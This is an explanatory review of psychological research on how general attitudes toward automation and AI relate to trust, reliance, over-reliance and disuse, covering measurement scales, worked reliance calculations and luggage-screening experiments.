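# How attitudes toward automation and AI affect trust, reliance, over-reliance and disuse

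## What attitude, trust and reliance mean, and how they are thought to connect

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an airliner's autopilot or an AI model that suggests a diagnosis. Since the 1970s psychologists and engineers have studied why people accept or refuse its help, and they have found that people sometimes reject useful automation and sometimes trust faulty automation. In the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In June 1995 the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had lost its satellite signal until the ship ran aground about 17 miles from where they thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997).

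An obvious explanation is that the mill operators' attitude toward automation was too negative and the ship's officers' was too positive. To test this, researchers have to separate several things that people usually call "trust". For example, a person can approve of automation in general but doubt a particular system, and can say they will use that system but then leave it switched off.

### The terms

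An attitude toward automation is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of automated systems or AI in general. For example, someone who thinks that computers usually make a job harder has an unfavourable attitude before using a particular system.

Propensity to trust is a person's stable tendency to trust machines, which exists before they have any experience of a particular system. The idea comes from research on trust between people. The engineers Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004), which is still the source of much of the field's vocabulary. They expected propensity to matter most at first, when the situation is ambiguous and a person has little else to go on, and to matter less as the person gains experience. A later replication study, *Trust in AI Revisited*, gives disposition a larger role. In its business sample, the system's performance did not significantly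 predict trust in the AI, though a non-significant result in one sample is weak evidence that performance makes no difference.

Trust is the attitude that a particular system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be let down. The uncertainty and risk matter because a person who checks every answer a calculator gives has no need to trust it. Lee and See settled on this definition after comparing others. Some scholars treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the state of vulnerability that results from acting. The willingness definition remains common. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, uses it and defines reliance separately as acting on advice. When questionnaires measure trust as willingness to depend on a system, they already measure an intention, so a high correlation between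 "trust" and "intention to use" may arise partly because the two sets of questions have the same content.

A reliance intention is a person's stated willingness to rely on a system. Reliance itself is behaviour, such as switching a system on, leaving it on or acting on its output. A person's reliance does not always match their stated intention or their trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because the customer has concluded that it is still the best option available. A customer who generally trusts the adviser can also decide that a particular tip is wrong.

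*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI only partly matched their behavior. People who reported higher reliance were more likely to follow the AI's advice. But reliance scores correlated only .26 with how often people used the AI's explanations to reach a decision, accounting for about 7% of the variation. People who turned to the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance.

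### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, introduced the standard names for the two failures, misuse and disuse, as part of a division of people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with the tasks that were not automated.

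In writing about AI, "misuse" now usually refers to deliberate harm, so "over-reliance" is the clearer word. One form of over-reliance is complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because they assume it is working. Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse in which people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs better, especially after they have seen the algorithm err.

Attitude does not fully explain disuse, much of which Parasuraman and Riley traced to false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1% of the safe cases. In 1,000 checks the alarm will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who starts to ignore it may have nothing against automation; the designer set the threshold without considering how rare the condition was. Parasuraman and Riley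 accordingly held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Calling behaviour misuse or disuse also requires a standard for what the person should have done. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, provides one: a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, so refusing a poor system does not count as disuse. Misuse is relying on the aid when one's own judgment would serve better.

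### From information to behaviour: Lee and See's model

Lee and See based their model on a general account of human behaviour by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to actions. In Lee and See's model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. For example, when an operator in a processing plant decides whether to hand a pump over to an automatic controller, trust is the operator's attitude toward the controller, and handing over the pump is reliance.

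The operator starts with information about the controller's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how its algorithm works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Some of this information comes from the control room display and the rest comes from colleagues. Hearsay can have a surprisingly strong effect. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowdown. The operator uses all this information to form beliefs, for instance that the controller keeps the flow steady but handles sudden changes poorly.

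Those beliefs then shape trust, but only partly through reasoning. The operator may weigh the controller's record, trust it as much as familiar equipment of the same kind, or simply feel uneasy about it. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, and they think feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Propensity to trust also affects trust at this step. Their diagram has no separate box for a general attitude toward automation. The closest item is "predisposition to trust", which affects trust but has no direct line to behaviour.

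The next step is the intention to rely, which depends on trust but also on workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. People with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be inaccurate. In another experiment, the experimenters based the automation on participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants were more confident in their own ability than in the automation.

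Time and circumstances can keep people from acting on their intentions. The operator may intend to use the controller but lack the seconds needed to engage it, or may set it up wrongly. Low reliance is therefore weak evidence of low trust. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, risk or self-confidence also affect a decision.

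The sequence is also a loop, because people base their later beliefs about a system on their experience of relying on it. An operator who distrusts a pump controller runs the pump by hand, never sees how the controller would have performed, and so gains no evidence that could change that opinion. This effect is stronger for some systems than for others. A device that marks possible targets on a screen displays its hits and misses even to someone who ignores it, whereas a pump controller's performance can be seen only when it is turned on. Lee and See suggest that this loop may be one reason trust does not fully recover when an unreliable system improves.

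The loop can also contribute to over-reliance. People check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. If a slight difference in initial trust leads one operator to switch the system on and another to leave it off, the first can end up using it for everything while the second never uses it.

Lee had earlier worked with Neville Moray on the timing of these changes, using a simulated plant. In their equation for trust, a fault has its largest effect on trust immediately, and the remaining effect fades exponentially. The equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. This is a very good fit, but it describes how reliance changes over time in people working with one system. It provides little evidence about whether people with warmer attitudes rely more than people with cooler ones.

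### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add that trust should also be specific, so that it follows differences between functions and changes from moment to moment. Specificity matters because a person who knows that a system is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust but still cannot tell which answers to reject.

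When a system's errors are random, a person can't tell which pieces of its advice are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best course is then to always follow the system if it does better on average than the person, and never if it does worse. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern that a person can recognise. Most research on AI advice assumes that they do, so researchers measure reliance one decision at a time.

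Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did so. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which needs only the advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer:

- over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Appropriate reliance means following a system's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose two people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with help from a system that is right on 80 of them. User A follows nearly every recommendation, and user B is wary.

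| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 76 | 48 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 76 + 4 = 80 | 48 + 16 = 64 |

The last row uses Schoeffer and colleagues' rule that final accuracy is the right advice a person follows plus the wrong advice the person overrides. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one. B over-relies far less than A but makes many more mistakes, so less over-reliance need not mean better decisions. A training course or warning label that made A behave like B would look like a success to anyone who measured only over-reliance.

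B is nevertheless better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who followed 52 recommendations picked at random, the same number as B, would expect about 51 correct decisions, 13 fewer than B. Someone who followed 92 at random would expect about 75, only 5 fewer than A. B does worse than A overall because B rejects too many recommendations. When a system is right 80% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 60 of its 100 recommendations will get less than 80% of decisions right, however well they choose. A gets the same number right as the system would have alone, because A corrected four of the system's errors but also rejected four of its right answers.

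All this treats every mistake as equally serious. If following one wrong recommendation could run a ship aground, while rejecting a right one adds a few minutes of checking, B's record might well be preferable.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) shows why researchers separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But the effect of explanations on people's readiness to follow the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

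The traditional count cannot distinguish people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter method in which the person answers, sees the advice, then answers again. They exclude cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because reliance can't be observed there, and calculate two measures from the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, among those where the person was right at first and the system was wrong.

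Suppose that user A, from the earlier example, first answered correctly on 60 of the 80 decisions that the system got right and on 10 of the 20 that it got wrong. In the first group, A made 20 errors and switched to the system's correct answer on 16 of them, so relative AI reliance is 80%. In the second group, A started with 10 correct answers and kept 4, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Of the 16 wrong recommendations that A "followed", 10 matched the mistake A had already made unaided, and A abandoned a correct answer on only 6. Those 6 cases matter more than the full 16 for judging whether a favourable attitude makes people easier to mislead.

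Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that recording a first answer also lets researchers work out the best result anyone could reach by combining what the person knew with what the AI knew, and then compare actual decisions with that result. The practice is now normal. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments asked for an answer before giving advice, including several that then used the traditional count.

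Asking people for their own answer first may also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have made one. An older pair of studies by Dzindolet and colleagues also suggests this effect. Participants glimpsed about 200 slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When they saw an automated detector's answer first, they erred on 27% of the slides that it got wrong and 13% of those that it got right. Because the task was yes-or-no, these are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other study, participants answered before seeing the detector's answer, and at the end chose whether their reward would depend on their own decisions or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate,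 81% chose their own.

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the reversal to the order of events. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the measure also changed, from answers on single slides to one choice between two track records. But if order explains even part of the reversal, experiments that ask people to answer before they see the advice will tend to understate over-reliance in workplaces where the advice arrives with the case.

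Both ways of counting need a known correct answer, so they work better for spotting a soldier in a photograph than for judging a draft letter or a piece of moral advice. Raees and Papangelis found little work on measuring reliance on systems whose output has no single right version. Most of their 22 experiments also used lay participants, mainly crowd workers, who had little at stake. Researchers can't solve the measurement problem by asking people how much they trust a system, because people may rate a system highly when it merely agrees with them.

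### The links to test

If attitudes explain over-reliance and disuse, a person's general view of automation should predict their trust in a particular system, even after they have seen how well it works. Trust should in turn predict reliance, including how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Even if each link holds, attitude could have only a slight effect on behaviour. For example, if attitude correlated .5 with trust, trust .5 with intention to rely, and intention .5 with reliance, and nothing else connected them, attitude and reliance would correlate only .125.

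The remaining link is from experience back to attitude, and it makes the other two harder to interpret. A survey may show that people who like automation use it more, but they may like it because it has worked well for them, while those who dislike it may have used a bad system early on and avoided automation since.

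## Questionnaires and reaction-time tests of attitudes

Researchers must measure a person's general attitude toward automation before they can test whether it predicts whether and how that person uses automation. Most use a questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The researchers then add up or average the ratings.

Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis help researchers judge such a questionnaire. Alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1, is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Factor analysis groups statements whose answers are correlated. Each group is a factor, and several factors suggest that the questionnaire measures several things. A questionnaire can have a high alpha and the expected factors but still fail to predict behaviour.

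### Complacency

One of the earliest scales came out of aviation. In one incident report from the 1970s, a captain typed a new cruising altitude into the flight computer, which erased an earlier instruction to cross a certain point at a given altitude. Neither pilot noticed in time, and the plane crossed 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence in the computer. In *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to measure the attitude behind such lapses. They called it "potential" because they expected a favourable attitude to cause poor monitoring only when combined with another factor, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience.

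Singh and colleagues developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale from 100 draft statements, which four readers familiar with incident reports cut to 20. Four of these are unscored fillers. The other 16 give a total between 16 and 80, and a higher total means a greater potential for complacency. The statements concern everyday devices, for example "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." The answers of 139 undergraduates formed four factors, which the researchers named confidence, reliance, trust and safety, plus a fifth for general attitudes to automation. No pilots took part, and the researchers left it to later work to test whether scores predict how well people monitor automation.

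Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the 12 statements they could obtain to 475 online workers. Neither a four-factor nor a one-factor model fitted the answers well. Alpha for the reliance, trust and safety groups was between .34 and .39, whereas Singh and colleagues had reported .85 to .95. The original sample was small, and some statements were outdated, such as those about library card catalogues and video recorders.

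Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that name no particular device, and these formed two scales. One is about using automation to lighten a workload ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload"), and the other is about monitoring it ("Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). The two scales correlated at only .14, so wanting to hand work to a machine seems to be largely separate from thinking it needs no monitoring.

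Merritt and colleagues also asked people how often they would check an automated system if they were very busy, for instance while riding in a self-driving car. People who thought monitoring was a waste of time said they would do less of it (a correlation of -.38). The workload scale and the 1993 scale barely predicted people's answers. Some correlation between attitudes and intentions was to be expected, because both were measured with questions about monitoring. The researchers recommended eye-tracking as a stronger test.

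### Trust, propensity and the belief in perfect automation

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in a particular system is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings.

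Scores on the scale rise when a system appears to perform better. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good versions, a very large difference. They also produced a three-item version of the scale, because stopping people to answer twelve questions disrupts the task researchers want to observe.

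Propensity-to-trust scales measure how much people trust machines in general, rather than a particular system. Merritt and colleagues' six-item version from 2013 includes "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and an opposite statement about generally distrusting them. Researchers use such scales to predict who will trust a system that is new to them and, as *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) sets out, who will comply with its recommendations. Trusting machines is distinct from being a trusting person in general. In the experiment with the three descriptions, propensity to trust machines correlated with trust in the systems that performed well, while propensity to trust other people did not correlate significantly with trust in any of the systems.

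The perfect automation schema scale measures a narrower belief. Dzindolet and colleagues had suggested that people who expect automation to be flawless lose more trust when it errs, and in 2015 a team led by Merritt wrote ten statements based on this idea. Some measure high expectations ("Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions"), and others measure all-or-none thinking ("If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken"). Researchers score the two parts separately, and only all-or-none thinking predicted the loss of trust after errors.

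This scale has also proved unstable. Its two parts correlated .05 and .38 in the 2015 samples but .60 among the 475 online workers, and alpha was below .7 for both parts. An experiment that finds no effect of the perfect automation schema may therefore have measured the belief poorly.

### General attitudes toward AI, and what a "negative" score means

*Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) introduced the GAAIS, now a common measure of attitudes to AI as a whole. Schepman and Rodway expected these attitudes to play a large part in whether people accept AI. Older questionnaires about accepting technology treated acceptance as a consumer's choice, but employers and governments often introduce AI without asking the people who will have to deal with it.

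Schepman and Rodway gave 32 draft statements to 99 British workers and kept the 20 that grouped most clearly. Twelve are positive, such as "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do." Eight are negative, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister." Each set has its own average score, from 1 to 5, and the researchers advise against combining the two scores.

Their reason is that many people hold both views at once. Of the 99 workers, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed with a draft statement that it threatens job security, so at least 62 agreed with both. When the researchers scored the two averages in the same direction, they correlated .59, well below what a single attitude would produce. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found the same two factors among 704 Hungarians.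 They link the positive factor to a motive to approach AI and the negative factor to a motive to avoid it.

Positive and negative statements can form separate factors simply because some people tend to agree with whatever statements they are given. This probably isn't the full explanation, since Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found that agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks, whereas people who generally trust others were more positive about its benefits.

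Jian and colleagues' trust scale also raises the question of whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and their answers on the scale split into a trust factor and a distrust factor. Someone can have little trust in a system, perhaps because they know little about it, without being suspicious of it.

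Reverse-coding makes the GAAIS easy to misread. Schepman and Rodway score "strongly disagree" as 5 on the negative statements, so a high score on either subscale means a favourable attitude to AI. A person who averages 4.5 on the "negative" subscale is therefore unworried by AI, not hostile to it. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, an experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones, uses the same scoring.

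Other researchers score the negative items less consistently. Rózsa and colleagues appear to have left them unreversed, so that a high score in their data means more hostility. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study from China, first describes higher values as indicating stronger negative views, and a few lines later as indicating greater tolerance of AI's limitations. A positive correlation between the negative subscale and reliance therefore means that unworried people rely more if the items were reversed, as in the original scoring, but that worried people rely more if they were not.

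Some researchers also ignore the advice against a single total. *Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers*, a Saudi study, added up all 20 answers and classed a total of 60 or less out of 100 as a negative attitude. Anyone who answers "neutral" throughout scores exactly 60 and so counts as negative. A total also hides mixed feelings. Because the negative items are reverse-scored, a person who strongly agrees with every statement, positive and negative, scores 68, the same as someone who mildly agrees with eight of the positive statements and is neutral about the rest.

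Even a clearly negative answer may not reflect prejudice. In *When self-control is no longer a protective factor*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave students, pilots and flight instructors a scale of only negative statements, such as "I think it is bad to rely too much on artificial intelligence." A careful pilot with a sound view of the autopilot could agree with that. Long and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of concerns and reservations, not of trust or reliance.

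### The implicit association test

Questionnaires can measure only what people are able and willing to report. With the implicit association test, which the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998, researchers instead infer an attitude from how fast people sort words or pictures.

A reaction-time test can compare a person's attitudes toward automation and manual control. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each by pressing a left or right key. In one round, words about automation share the left key with pleasant words such as "joy", and words about manual control share the right key with unpleasant words. In another round, automation shares a key with the unpleasant words and manual control with the pleasant ones. Sorting is easier when the person already associates the two categories that share a key. If the person is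 faster when automation is paired with pleasant words, researchers infer a favourable implicit attitude toward automation.

The usual score is the difference between the average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds with the pleasant pairing and 800 with the unpleasant one, and whose standard deviation is 250, scores 100 ÷ 250 = 0.4. The division keeps people from getting large scores just because they are slow at everything. The score is relative, so a 0.4 could come from liking automation or from disliking manual control.

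Scores on implicit tests correlate only weakly with questionnaire scores. In 2005 Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues pooled 126 studies on many topics and found an average correlation of .24. The correlation may be even weaker for attitudes toward automation. In 2013 Merritt and colleagues gave people both an implicit test and the propensity-to-trust questionnaire, and the two scores did not correlate significantly.

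Noise explains part of the disagreement between questionnaires and implicit tests, because people who take an implicit test twice typically get scores that correlate only about .5. But it cannot explain all of it, because a questionnaire with a reliability of .9 could still correlate with such a test at up to about .67 if both measured the same attitude. Either the two methods measure partly different things, or the sorting times also reflect something other than attitude, such as familiarity with the words.

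### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Questionnaires are very good at predicting what people say they will do. McGrath and colleagues asked people who had read a short description of a system whether they would follow its recommendation. A model that included trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in those intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor. But nobody used a system, and people rated their trust and their intentions one after the other, about the same text.

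The link between trust and reported use is weaker. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) introduced a trust scale with four parts: emotional trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Trust scores correlated .44 with how often people said they used generative AI. Here too, people may have used it before they came to trust it.

Observed behaviour is harder to predict. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) compared several questionnaires against the same decision. The participants, 385 British adults recruited online, each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms. They chose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care, then read advice from an AI model and chose again. Afterwards they filled in the questionnaires, including a new one about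 the advice. The new questionnaire's trust items include "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and its distrust items include "The idea of trusting this AI advice makes me uneasy."

Reliance meant switching to the AI's recommendation. Only the 146 people whose first choice differed from it could switch, so the correlations are based on those people.

A correlation is easier to picture as a probability. If both scores are normally distributed, a person above the median on the questionnaire has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of also being above the median on reliance, where *r* is the correlation. This probability is 50% when *r* is 0 and 100% when *r* is 1. The percentages are only approximate for this study because each person either switched or did not.

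| Questionnaire | What the statements are about | Correlation with switching (95% interval) | Chance that a high scorer is also high on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | This piece of advice | .35 (.20 to .49) | 61% |
| Jian and colleagues' scale | The system | .24 (.09 to .39) | 58% |
| Propensity to trust technology | Technology in general | .07 (-.10 to .23) | 52% |
| New scale, distrust items | This piece of advice | -.19 (-.34 to -.02) | 44% |

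Propensity to trust, a general attitude, predicted whether people took the advice little better than chance, and even the top of its interval corresponds to only 57%. But it correlated .53 with the trust items, so it was clearly related to how people said they felt about the advice.

Among the three positive figures, the correlation is higher when the questions are closer to the decision. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle from the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same thing. With a sample of 146, the gap between .35 and .24 could be due to chance.

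The trust figures may be inflated because people answered the questionnaires after deciding, and someone who has just switched to the AI's advice is likely to report feeling comfortable about following it. But a single yes-or-no choice is also a noisy measure of how much a person tends to rely on AI, and that noise lowers every correlation in the table. A fairer test would give the questionnaires first and then observe many decisions.

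Kopka and colleagues also counted any switch toward the AI as reliance, whether or not its advice was right, so none of these figures shows who over-relies. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI, argues that neither a high nor a low trust score establishes good judgment. To assess judgment, researchers need to know whether a person's trust changes with evidence of how well the system performs, and whether their behavior fits the risk.

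## Experiments that trace attitudes into trust and reliance

Researchers have doubted since the 1990s that a general attitude toward automation predicts what a person does with a particular machine. Parasuraman and Riley cited two studies that found no relation between people's attitudes and how much they relied on automation. One was by Singh and colleagues, who also wrote the complacency scale. In the other, a series of experiments by Riley, people did two simple computer tasks at once and could hand one over to automation.

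Riley compared how airline pilots and students used automation in tasks unrelated to flying. When the automation failed, almost all the students switched it off, but nearly half the pilots kept using it, even though it was hurting their results and they were competing for awards. Parasuraman and Riley suspected that the pilots had carried over a habit of relying on automation in the cockpit. If so, habits from past experience can affect reliance even when an attitude questionnaire does not detect them. But pilots and students also differ in age, training and other ways that might explain the result.

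The two null results from the early studies count against a strong relation but not against a slight one. Researchers would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .125, the figure in the earlier example of three links, and few laboratory experiments on automation are that large.

### Trust and liking in a luggage-screening task

Early experiments on trust in a particular machine produced conflicting results. Drzakowski (2005) describes two of them in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*. In 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and trust in the automation correlated .71 with the time people spent in automatic mode. But in a nearly identical simulation of a juice plant, which Lee and Moray ran in 1992, people used the automation more as their trust in it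 fell. Most of them had been running the pump by hand when faults appeared, so they may have tried the automation because manual control was not working.

Drzakowski, then a master's student at Michigan State University, tested trust in a different task, in which 253 undergraduates acted as airport security screeners for 20 minutes. They looked at X-ray images of suitcases and decided whether to search or clear each one. Of the suitcases, 30% contained a gun or knife. Participants gained 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one, with smaller rewards and penalties for the other decisions. The best scorer in each group won $50.

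Before deciding about a bag, students could consult an "Automatic Weapons Detector", which took five seconds. Drzakowski randomly assigned each student one of two versions and described it to them accurately. The better version was right 85% of the time and never broke down. The worse one was right 65% of the time and sometimes displayed an error message instead of a recommendation.

At the start, the students filled in the 1993 complacency scale, which Drzakowski treated as a measure of general trust in machines. They rated their trust in the detector after a one-minute demonstration and again after the task. They rated their liking for the detector only at the end.

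Most students seldom consulted the detector, and 18 never did. This was not necessarily disuse, because a student could spend those five seconds looking at another bag. But it left Drzakowski with too little data on how people monitor a machine they are using, so she had 124 students use a detector that came on automatically for every bag. The results on monitoring come from this group, and the results on use come from the 129 students who could choose whether to consult the detector.

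General trust in machines correlated .23 with trust in the detector before the task, but the correlation was close to zero after 20 minutes of screening. The students had evidently replaced some of their expectations with what they saw the detector do.

Trust in the detector was in turn related to use. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations. "Catching errors" means overriding the detector when it was wrong, so a lower rate means more over-reliance.

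| Rating | When students gave it | Relation to using the detector | Relation to catching its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the detector | Before the task | .32 | -.15 (not significant) |
| Trust in the detector | After the task | .39 | -.36 |
| Confidence in their own screening | Before the task | -.11 (not significant) | .01 (not significant) |

The students' trust ratings from before the task are more informative than those from afterwards, because their behaviour during the task could not have caused them. These earlier ratings predicted how often students used the detector, but did not significantly predict whether they caught its errors. Students who trusted the detector more afterwards had caught fewer errors, but perhaps they trusted it because they hadn't noticed the errors.

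If general trust in machines affected use of the detector only through trust in the detector, then by these figures general trust and use would correlate at roughly .23 × .32 = .07. Kopka and colleagues found the same correlation between propensity to trust technology and taking an AI's medical advice.

General trust did not predict monitoring either, correlating at only -.06 with catching errors. Drzakowski pointed out that screening bags was the students' only task, whereas Singh and colleagues expected complacency to cause trouble mainly when people are busy. The flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman and Riley reviewed support this explanation. People detected far fewer failures of an automated system when they had other tasks too. When monitoring was their only job, they detected nearly all failures, which left little room for attitudes to make a difference.

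Liking predicted use best, with a correlation of .61. Liking is different from trust, since a driver may enjoy a navigation app's voice but doubt its directions. Yet the two overlap so much that, when Drzakowski put both into one model, trust no longer significantly predicted use.

It is hard to tell whether liking caused use, because students rated their liking at the end. Drzakowski argued that it probably did. If use caused liking, she reasoned, using the better detector should have increased liking more than using the worse one, and she found no such difference. But people can come to like a machine through familiarity, regardless of how well it works. Another of her results suggests that this happened. Students who had to use the detector on every bag liked it more than those who could choose whether to use it, and she attributed the difference to their greater use of it.

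To test whether liking the detector led students to use it, she tried to vary how much they liked it by calling it "your automated assistant" for some and using its technical name for others. The friendlier label did not significantly change how much they liked it, so the experiment shows only that liking and use were correlated.

The evidence that trust causes use has a similar weakness. Drzakowski assigned the detector's quality at random, but her main tests compared students' own trust ratings with their behaviour. Comparing the two groups directly would not isolate the effect of trust either, because one group had both a better detector and a better description of it. Her table also lists higher trust ratings for the group with the worse detector, perhaps because of a labelling mistake.

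### Trust that people bring and trust that they learn

The psychologists Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen argued in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008) that if general trust in machines stops predicting trust in a detector after 20 minutes, "trust" may mean something different at the start and at the end. In their experiment, 255 students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using an automated aid to screen X-rays of luggage.

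Merritt and Ilgen distinguished dispositional trust, which people bring to a machine, from history-based trust, which they form by using it. People's answers about the two kinds related differently to other measures, such as personality and the machine's actual performance. A researcher who asks about trust only once may therefore be measuring mostly a person's disposition or mostly the machine's record, depending on when they ask.

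They also found that people who used identical machines perceived them differently, and that these perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the machine's real characteristics explained. Some of that 52% probably arises because people rated both their perceptions and their trust, and someone who feels positive about a machine tends to rate it highly on everything. The task and sample size are very close to Drzakowski's, so the two studies may share participants and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

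Merritt and her colleagues next studied when prior attitudes persist after people use a machine. In their 2013 experiment, participants took the implicit association test and a propensity-to-trust questionnaire before another X-ray task. The researchers varied how many errors the automated aid made and how obvious they were, so that each participant saw it perform clearly well, clearly badly and ambiguously.

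When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with more favourable implicit attitudes trusted it more. Propensity to trust separately increased trust, so people who scored high on both trusted the aid most. This is consistent with people judging a machine by their existing attitudes when they cannot tell how well it is performing.

But even when the aid made obvious errors, people who scored high on both measures trusted it more than others did. Clear evidence seems to reduce the influence of prior attitudes without always removing it.

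Merritt and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust a machine, and suggested that changing implicit attitudes might help calibrate trust. This would help only people whose trust was too low or too high. Making everyone feel better about automation would also raise trust in unreliable automation. The researchers manipulated the aid's performance but only measured people's attitudes, so another difference between people, such as experience with computers, could explain part of the relation between attitudes and trust. The result also concerns trust, not whether people followed the aid.

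### Mood and liking

To test whether feelings cause reliance, Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, showed participants video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood. The participants then screened X-ray images with a fictitious automated system. At five points, Merritt measured their trust in the system, their liking for it, their reliance on it, and how accurate they thought the system and they themselves were.

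Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout the task, although their happiness had nothing to do with the system's quality. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance, but later trust predicted it instead. This makes sense if people first go by how they feel about a system and only later by whether they expect it to help them.

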